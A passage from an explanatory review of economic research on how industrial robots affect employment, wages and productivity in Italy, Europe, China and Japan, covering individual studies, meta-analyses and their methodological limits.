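Outside car making, the number of robot importers in an industry has a correlation of 0.79 with its stock of robots in the IFR data, so the two sources agree fairly well on where the robots are. But the IFR's industry categories are too broad for comparing similar companies. When Bonfiglioli and colleagues based their exposure measure on IFR figures for 13 manufacturing industries, they found no significant effect on employment.

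### Did Italy follow Germany?

Italy has had the second-largest stock of robots in Europe since the early 1990s, and its robots are less concentrated in car making than Germany's. *Robots and employment* (Dottori, 2020), a Bank of Italy study, compared 784 local labor markets between 1991 and 2016. Average exposure was 2.3 robots per 1,000 workers, half the German level. The instrument was robot adoption in eight other European countries, and the controls included trade and computer investment, as in the German study.

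The table gives the effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers on employment growth over the whole period, in percent, with standard errors in parentheses. The first column of results counts every labor market equally, and the second gives more weight to those with more workers in 1991.

| Employment | Equal weights | Weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|
| Total | +0.02 (0.69) | −1.08 (0.76) |
| Manufacturing | −2.16 (1.58) | −2.22 (1.28) |
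| Outside manufacturing | +0.18 (0.58) | −0.73 (0.57) |

None of these estimates is significant at the 5% level, and only the weighted loss in manufacturing is significant at the 10% level. The standard errors are conventional, so even that result may overstate the evidence. Unlike in Germany, there is no clear gain outside manufacturing. Dottori did find a hint of the German pattern in the half of the labor markets where robots were already more common. The manufacturing loss was concentrated in those markets, and employment in other sectors also did better there.

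The Italian growth figures alone do not rule out a loss as large as the French one. The French fall of 0.69 points in the employment-to-population ratio is about 1.1% of employment, almost exactly the weighted Italian estimate for total employment. But Dottori also estimated the effect on employment as a share of the working-age population, and on this measure the two countries differ. The Italian effect is +0.12 points with equal weights (standard error 0.20) and +0.01 points with employment weights (standard error 0.26). Both 95% confidence intervals exclude the French estimate of −0.69, though that estimate also has a wide margin of error.

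The evidence for a manufacturing loss is also weak because manufacturing employment was already growing more slowly between 1981 and 1991, by 1.1% per unit of exposure, in the places that later had more exposure. This difference is not significant (standard error 0.8), but it is half the size of the later one and arose in less than half the time. Car plants also complicate the evidence, because the most exposed labor market was Termini Imerese in Sicily, whose car plant closed in 2011.

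As in Germany, workers who already had factory jobs tended to keep them. Dottori followed about 150,000 people who were aged 22 to 41 in 1993 and had worked in manufacturing for at least two years. Through 2016, a worker at the 75th percentile of robot exposure worked about 4 more days a year than one at the 25th percentile. The more exposed worker spent about 8 more days a year at the original company and fewer at other employers. Daily pay at the original company was about 1% higher, but average pay across all employers was not significantly different.

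The statistical evidence for these gains is weaker than it looks because Dottori treated the same industry in different provinces as separate evidence, much as the German draft did with federal states. If correcting this raised the Italian standard errors as much as it raised the German standard error for earnings, the increase in time at the original company would still be significant, but only barely, and the gains in total days and earnings would no longer be significant. Companies may also have kept their better workers, but Dottori could not test this properly because the records do not include education.

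Older workers gained less time at their original company than those in the middle of the age range. Dottori suggests that companies with more robots may have encouraged early retirement, which would fit the German evidence on older factory workers.

Most of the adjustment came through new workers, as in Germany. In the average labor market, the share of people entering employment who went into manufacturing fell from 24.1% in 1993 to 16.2% in 2016. Dottori defined entrants as people who had not held a job in the previous three years. The share of entrants going into an industry fell more where exposure was higher, and he estimates that robots account for about a fifth of manufacturing's decline, or roughly 1.6 of the 7.9 percentage points. This calculation also scales up local differences to the whole country. The underlying effect is nearly three times its standard error, which makes it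 clearer than the effect on total manufacturing employment.

Dottori attributes Italy's resemblance to Germany partly to job protection, which favors people with jobs over job seekers in both countries. That is plausible, but his study does not compare places or companies with different levels of protection. France also protects permanent employees, so job protection cannot by itself explain why the French estimate is so different.

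Robots may also change which jobs people do without changing how many people work, so an effect near zero on total employment can hide gains in some occupations and losses in others. In *What workers and robots do* (Caselli, Fracasso and colleagues, 2025), a study of Italy between 2011 and 2018, the effects ranged from positive to negative depending on the physical activities in each occupation. Where robot adoption rose more, the share of local workers who operate robots rose, and the share whose jobs make heavy use of the torso fell.

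### What do studies of several European countries add?

Studies that pool several countries find smaller effects than the French one. *The impact of industrial robots on EU employment and wages* (Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler, 2018) applied the American method to regions in six countries, including Italy. Together, the six countries had 85.5% of the EU's industrial robots. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the employment rate by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points. At France's employment rate of 0.64, that would be 2.5 to 3.1 jobs lost per robot. The study found no robust effect on wages.

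Dottori reports that Chiacchio and colleagues attribute Europe's smaller job loss, compared with the United States, to stronger job protection. But their estimate is an average across six countries, so it could come from a modest loss in all of them or from a large loss in some and none in others. Their data also end in 2007, before most of the German manufacturing loss and much of the French one. Dottori cites a 2020 study of 14 European countries, by Klenert, Fernández-Macías and Antón, that found no negative relationship between robots and employment, though it did not try to establish cause and effect.

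More recent evidence suggests that robots may harm household incomes more than employment. Valentini (2026), in *Robotisation, Employment and Income*, studied 113 eurozone regions between 2002 and 2017. Robots had little effect on employment growth, but household incomes grew more slowly in regions with more robots, except where very large companies dominated. Valentini suggests that workers moved into lower-quality jobs. Household income is only indirect evidence of this, because it also depends on pensions, benefits and how many people in a household work.

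Large companies raised incomes and employment only in regions with substantial robot exposure. Where exposure was low, Valentini suggests, they may have held wages down because workers had few other employers to choose from. If so, the same number of robots could affect a region with one huge car plant differently from a region of small workshops.

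## Do the findings hold in China and Japan, and when all studies are pooled?

The main studies of China and Japan found opposite effects on employment. In China, people in cities with more exposure to robots were more likely to be out of work. In Japan, industries whose robots became cheaper employed more people. The average effects across all countries are close to zero, but results vary so much that these averages are a poor guide to any one country.

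### Did Chinese workers lose jobs?

China had few robots before 2010 and then added them much faster than the United States or Europe had. In *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024) followed 7,098 people between 2010 and 2016, all aged 16 to 59 with wage jobs outside farming in 2010. Their data came from the China Family Panel Studies, a national survey that interviews the same people every two years. They based each city's exposure to robots on its industry mix in 2000 and used robot adoption in nine European countries as the instrument.

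The survey follows the same people over time, so the study can test whether they became less likely to have a job as exposure in their city rose, relative to people in cities where it rose less. Because the study compares each person with themselves, lasting differences between people, such as ability, cannot explain the results. The table shows the effect of raising exposure by one standard deviation, a measure of how much exposure typically varies across cities and years.

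| Outcome | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | −5.4 percentage points | 1.2 |
| Unemployed | +4.3 percentage points | 0.8 |
| Out of the labor force | +1.2 percentage points | 0.7 |
| Hourly earnings | −7.8% | 3.6 |
| Monthly hours | +8.0% | 1.9 |
| Annual earnings | +6.8% | 5.9 |

On average, 81% of the sample had a job, so a fall of 5.4 percentage points is a loss of about 7%. The changes in annual earnings and in the share of people out of the labor force are not statistically significant.

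The figures for earnings and hours cover only people with jobs, and they stop at 2014 because a technical problem left gaps in the 2016 income data. Giuntella and colleagues conclude that people worked longer to make up for lower hourly pay. But they calculated hourly pay by dividing earnings by reported hours, so anyone who overstates their hours will also appear to earn less per hour. The evidence that total pay did not fall is therefore stronger than the evidence that hourly pay did. The size of the increase in hours is also uncertain. It was 14% in an earlier version of the paper, *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2022).

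Employment fell most among people with a middle-school education or less, by 7.2 points, and did not change significantly among those with at least three years of college. It fell by 6.9 points among people aged 45 to 59 and by about 4 points among younger people. It also fell more among men than among women.

Older and younger workers also responded differently. Among those aged 45 to 59, one standard deviation more exposure raised early retirement by 0.4 percentage points, from an average of 1%. Among those aged 16 to 24, it raised participation in technical training by 4.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.4%. This is better evidence on training than the German study provides, because respondents to the Chinese survey reported whether they had taken a course. Exposure did not affect attendance at political training, which suggests that people were not simply taking more courses of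 every kind. According to the 2022 version, households also borrowed about 10% more, which let them maintain their spending.

In China, unlike in Germany and Italy, people who already had jobs lost them. Giuntella and colleagues do not test why. Their sample leaves out people who took their first wage job after 2010, so they would miss any jobs that robots created for school leavers or for farmers moving to the city.

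### How large is the Chinese effect per robot?

The Chinese result cannot be compared directly with the American loss of six jobs per robot, because it is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in robots per 1,000 workers. A standard deviation might be half a robot per 1,000 workers in one dataset and five in another, so the same effect per robot could look ten times as large in the second. Converting the Chinese estimate would mean dividing it by the size of its standard deviation, which the article does not give.

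As a rough calculation, a fall of 5.4 points among 1,000 workers like those in the sample means 54 lost jobs. If the standard deviation were one robot per 1,000 workers, that would be 54 jobs per robot. To match the American estimate, the standard deviation would have to be nine robots per 1,000 workers, or between four and five if only half of a city's workers were like those in the sample. Both figures seem too high, because in 2016 China still had fewer robots per 1,000 workers than the United States, which had 1.6 in 2014. The implied loss per robot is therefore probably several times the American one, which is large enough to suggest that the estimate includes the effects of something besides robots.

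Giuntella and colleagues found that their results hardly changed when they controlled for each city's trade and foreign investment. The results were also similar when they left out either the car industry or electronics, the industry with the most influence on the estimate, and remained significant with shift-share standard errors. But the article does not describe a test that holds the overall share of manufacturing constant, as the American study did. Chinese manufacturing was slowing in these years for other reasons. *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, a draft paper by Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025) for the 2026 meeting of the American Economic Association, reports that its export growth fell from 30% in 2010 to −7% in 2016.

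Ma and colleagues compared Chinese prefectures to see whether robots made this slowdown better or worse for workers. They measured robots using customs records of imports instead of estimating exposure from industry mix. For an average export shock, employment did better by about 0.16 percentage points in a prefecture at the 75th percentile of initial robot installations than in one at the 25th. Companies in places with more robots made up for lost exports by selling more within China.

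This does not contradict the finding of job losses, because Ma and colleagues estimated how robots changed the effect of falling exports, not how robots affected employment overall. Robots could have reduced employment in general and still helped some companies survive the loss of foreign customers.

### Why do studies of Japan use robot prices?

Japan had its robot boom in the 1980s, at least ten years before any other country. The IFR's figures begin in 1993, after the boom was over, so they miss the period that matters most. The usual instrument, robot adoption in other countries, does not work for Japan either, because no other country followed a similar path. The IFR also leaves out clean-room robots, which work in the dust-free rooms where companies make electronics, while the Japan Robot Association has counted them since the mid-1990s.

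Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) nevertheless applied the American approach to Japan with IFR data. They found no clear relationship between robots and total employment, but a positive one in manufacturing. Three of these economists then tried a different method in *Robots and Employment: Evidence from Japan, 1978–2017* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024). They used the Japanese association's shipment records, which give the number and value of robots sold to each industry for each application, such as welding or assembly. Dividing value by number gives the average price of a robot.

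Industries buy different kinds of robots. In 1982, welding robots made up 46% of robot spending by makers of cars and other transport equipment, but only 3% of spending by makers of electrical machinery, who mostly bought assembly robots. Welding robots then became much cheaper, while the price of assembly robots fell less. To measure how much cheaper robots became for each industry, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito calculated

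Log robot price for an industry = the sum, over all applications, of (the application's initial share of the industry's robot spending) × (the log of the application's price)

If the price of welding robots halved and other prices stayed the same, this index would fall by about 27% for transport equipment and 2% for electrical machinery. The question is whether employment would then grow faster in transport equipment than in electrical machinery. Prices have an advantage over robot counts because they depend largely on progress in making robots, while the number of robots an industry buys also depends on how well its own business is doing.

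### Did cheaper robots create jobs in Japan?

In the October 2022 manuscript of the article, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito estimate that a 1% fall in robot prices raised the number of robots by 1.54% and employment by 0.44%. This implies about 0.28% more jobs for every 1% more robots, the figure they reported in a 2021 column on the website of RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. The employment gain was similar for men and women, for high-school and college graduates, and for young and old.

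Strong demand for robots could push up their prices, which would distort the estimate. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito therefore repeated the analysis with the prices of exported robots, which depend less on conditions in Japanese industry. The result was almost the same (0.41%).

It is less obvious why employment should respond so strongly. In standard theory, a 1% fall in robot prices changes employment by

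(ε − σ) × s percent

where s is robots' share of production costs, ε measures how strongly customers respond to lower prices, and σ measures how easily producers can replace workers with robots. If robots were 1% of costs, ε would have to exceed σ by 44 to produce a gain of 0.44%, which is not realistic. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito suggest that the robots that became cheaper also became able to do more tasks, which saved companies far more than the lower price did. Their estimate thus measures the effect of better robots as well as cheaper ones.

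Robot prices are hard to compare over time because a robot from 2017 does more than one from 1978 at the same price. With prices adjusted for quality, a 1% fall raised employment by only 0.02% to 0.04%. The effect may be smaller partly because adjusted prices fell much further, so a 1% fall is a smaller share of the total decline. Lower prices still raise employment, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how one measures price. The analysis also covers only 13 industries, one of which combines everything outside manufacturing.

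The data on output partly support their explanation. A 1% fall in robot prices raised an industry's output by 0.62%, and the extra sales were in Japan rather than abroad. They suggested in their 2021 column that exports drove the growth in jobs, but in the later manuscript they found no significant effect on exports. The growth in Japan therefore apparently did not depend on exports, though the growth in services near car plants in Germany may have.

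Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito also compared local labor markets over fifteen-year periods, using robot prices as the instrument. The table shows the effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers.

| Outcome | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +1.9% | 1.0 |
| Population | +1.8% | 0.9 |
| Employment-to-population ratio | +0.12 percentage points | 0.21 |
| Manufacturing employment | +5.9% | 2.0 |
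| Employment outside manufacturing | +0.8% | 1.0 |
| Average hours | −1.9% | 0.5 |
| Hourly wages | +4.0% | 0.9 |

This pattern of gains in manufacturing and no clear change elsewhere is nearly the reverse of the German one. The results for hours and hourly pay are also the reverse of those in China.

But population grew almost as much as employment, so the share of people with jobs did not change significantly. In their column, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito compare robots to magnets that kept workers from leaving for other regions. If so, some of the jobs gained in one place were lost in another, and the local increase of 1.9% overstates any national gain. The employment-to-population ratio is the fairer measure for comparing Japan with the United States and France. The 95% range for Japan's change in that ratio (−0.29 to +0.54 points) excludes losses as large as the American 0.39 points or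 the French 0.69.

Japanese employment practices may help explain the difference. Large manufacturers offered long-term employment and moved workers between jobs, and their unions represented everyone at the company rather than a single occupation. One early line of welding robots took over the work of 20 welders on two shifts, and a company with these practices could find those welders other work. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito base this explanation partly on interviews with three robot makers, who all said robots had not led to job losses. Robot makers have an interest in saying so, and the study does not test whether companies with other practices fared worse.

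Another Japanese study, *Robotics technology and firm-level employment adjustment in Japan* (2021), found that robots reduced manufacturing companies' net employment growth. It combined employment records for the companies' divisions with the number of robots installed in each industry. When an industry installed more robots, its companies created more jobs in some divisions and cut more in others, but the cuts were larger.

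The two results may both be correct. An industry can gain jobs through new companies even while existing ones shrink, and the number of robots in an industry reflects its business conditions as well as progress in robotics. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito also cite an independent 2020 study by Dekle that found robots increased employment in Japanese industries. The evidence for Japan leans toward job gains, or at least against large losses, but the studies do not all agree.

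### What happens when economists pool the studies?

*Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which combines the estimates from many studies to find their average and see why they differ. It pooled 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies and 195 estimates of their effect on wages from 19 of those studies. It found that both effects are minimal overall.

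Because the studies use different units, Guarascio and colleagues converted each estimate into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is roughly the number of observations. In a 2024 working-paper version, *Will robot replace workers?* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic), the average correlation is −0.02 for employment and −0.03 for wages.

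Converting the estimates to correlations makes it possible to average the studies, but it discards the number of jobs lost or gained per robot. The American estimate (a fall of 0.39 points, with a standard error of 0.09, in 722 zones) and the French one (a fall of 0.69 points, with a standard error of 0.24, in 297 zones) both become correlations of about −0.16, although the first means six jobs lost per robot and the second nearly eleven. A small correlation shows that robots explain little of the variation in employment, which can be true even if each robot eliminates many jobs.

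Publication bias, where some results are more likely to be published than others, can also distort an average. If journals favored studies that found significant job losses, small and imprecise studies would be published mainly when they happened to find large losses. Guarascio and colleagues therefore checked whether less precise estimates were more negative. They found no significant sign of this for employment, and the corrected average remained close to zero.

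For wages, they did find a bias toward negative results, but only with some of their methods. In *Robots and Wages*, Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2025) pooled 2,468 estimates from 55 papers. They also found an average effect on wages close to zero, but little publication bias except in studies of the United States, where negative results were more likely to be published. Their sample is more than twelve times as large, so a general bias in the wage literature seems doubtful.

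### What does an average near zero hide?

An average effect of zero can include gains and losses that matter a great deal to the people affected. In Germany, job losses in manufacturing and gains in services roughly cancel out, but the new service jobs mostly went to different people. Pooling also mixes studies of different questions. A positive estimate for companies that buy robots and a negative one for their industry can both be correct, as in France, but their average describes neither effect.

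Guarascio and colleagues found that employment estimates for the United States were clearly more negative than others, and that jobs with less routine work did better. Studies that did not try to separate cause from effect reported more favorable employment results, which fits the French case, where the loss was smaller without the instrument. Wage results were worse in manufacturing and for workers with mid-level skills. These wage differences are less certain than the American employment losses, because Jurkat and colleagues, with a larger sample, found no economically significant wage effect for any group of countries or workers.

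Averaging cannot correct mistakes that the studies share. Most of them use the IFR's industry figures, and many copy the American study's instrument, which is vulnerable to worldwide shocks. Adding more such estimates would make the average look more precise without removing the shared error. The average also gives no extra weight to countries with more robots, so it underrepresents China, which has about two fifths of the world's robots but a far smaller share of the research.

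### Do robots raise productivity enough to create jobs?

Explanations of how robots create jobs usually rely on robots raising productivity. In *Do robots boost productivity?*, Schneider (2025) pooled 1,849 estimates from 85 studies and found that robots have so far given productivity a small boost at best. He also found strong publication bias toward positive results, so the published studies make robots look more productive than they are. Schneider works for a university and for VDMA, a German machinery industry association, which makes his unflattering result about robots somewhat more convincing.

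The gains also seem to shrink as companies add more robots, perhaps because they automate the easiest tasks first. Schneider cites a study by Almeida and Sequeira that found much smaller gains between 2008 and 2017 than in earlier years, and one by Park and colleagues that found no direct effect on productivity in South Korea.

This is a problem for the optimistic account. If the typical robot saves little money, it creates few new jobs in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, so we should not expect new service jobs to make up for lost factory jobs everywhere. The German gains, which depended on car making, may be an exception.

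But a small average gain does not rule out large gains inside factories. Schneider describes a study of 260 European regions by Capello and colleagues, which found no effect of robots on productivity between 2013 and 2017. They attributed this mainly to workers moving from manufacturing into less productive sectors. If a factory becomes more productive but its former workers, or the young people it no longer hires, take jobs in cleaning or security, the region's average productivity may not rise. The shift into services protects total employment, but it can also hide the factory productivity gains that helped fund those service jobs.
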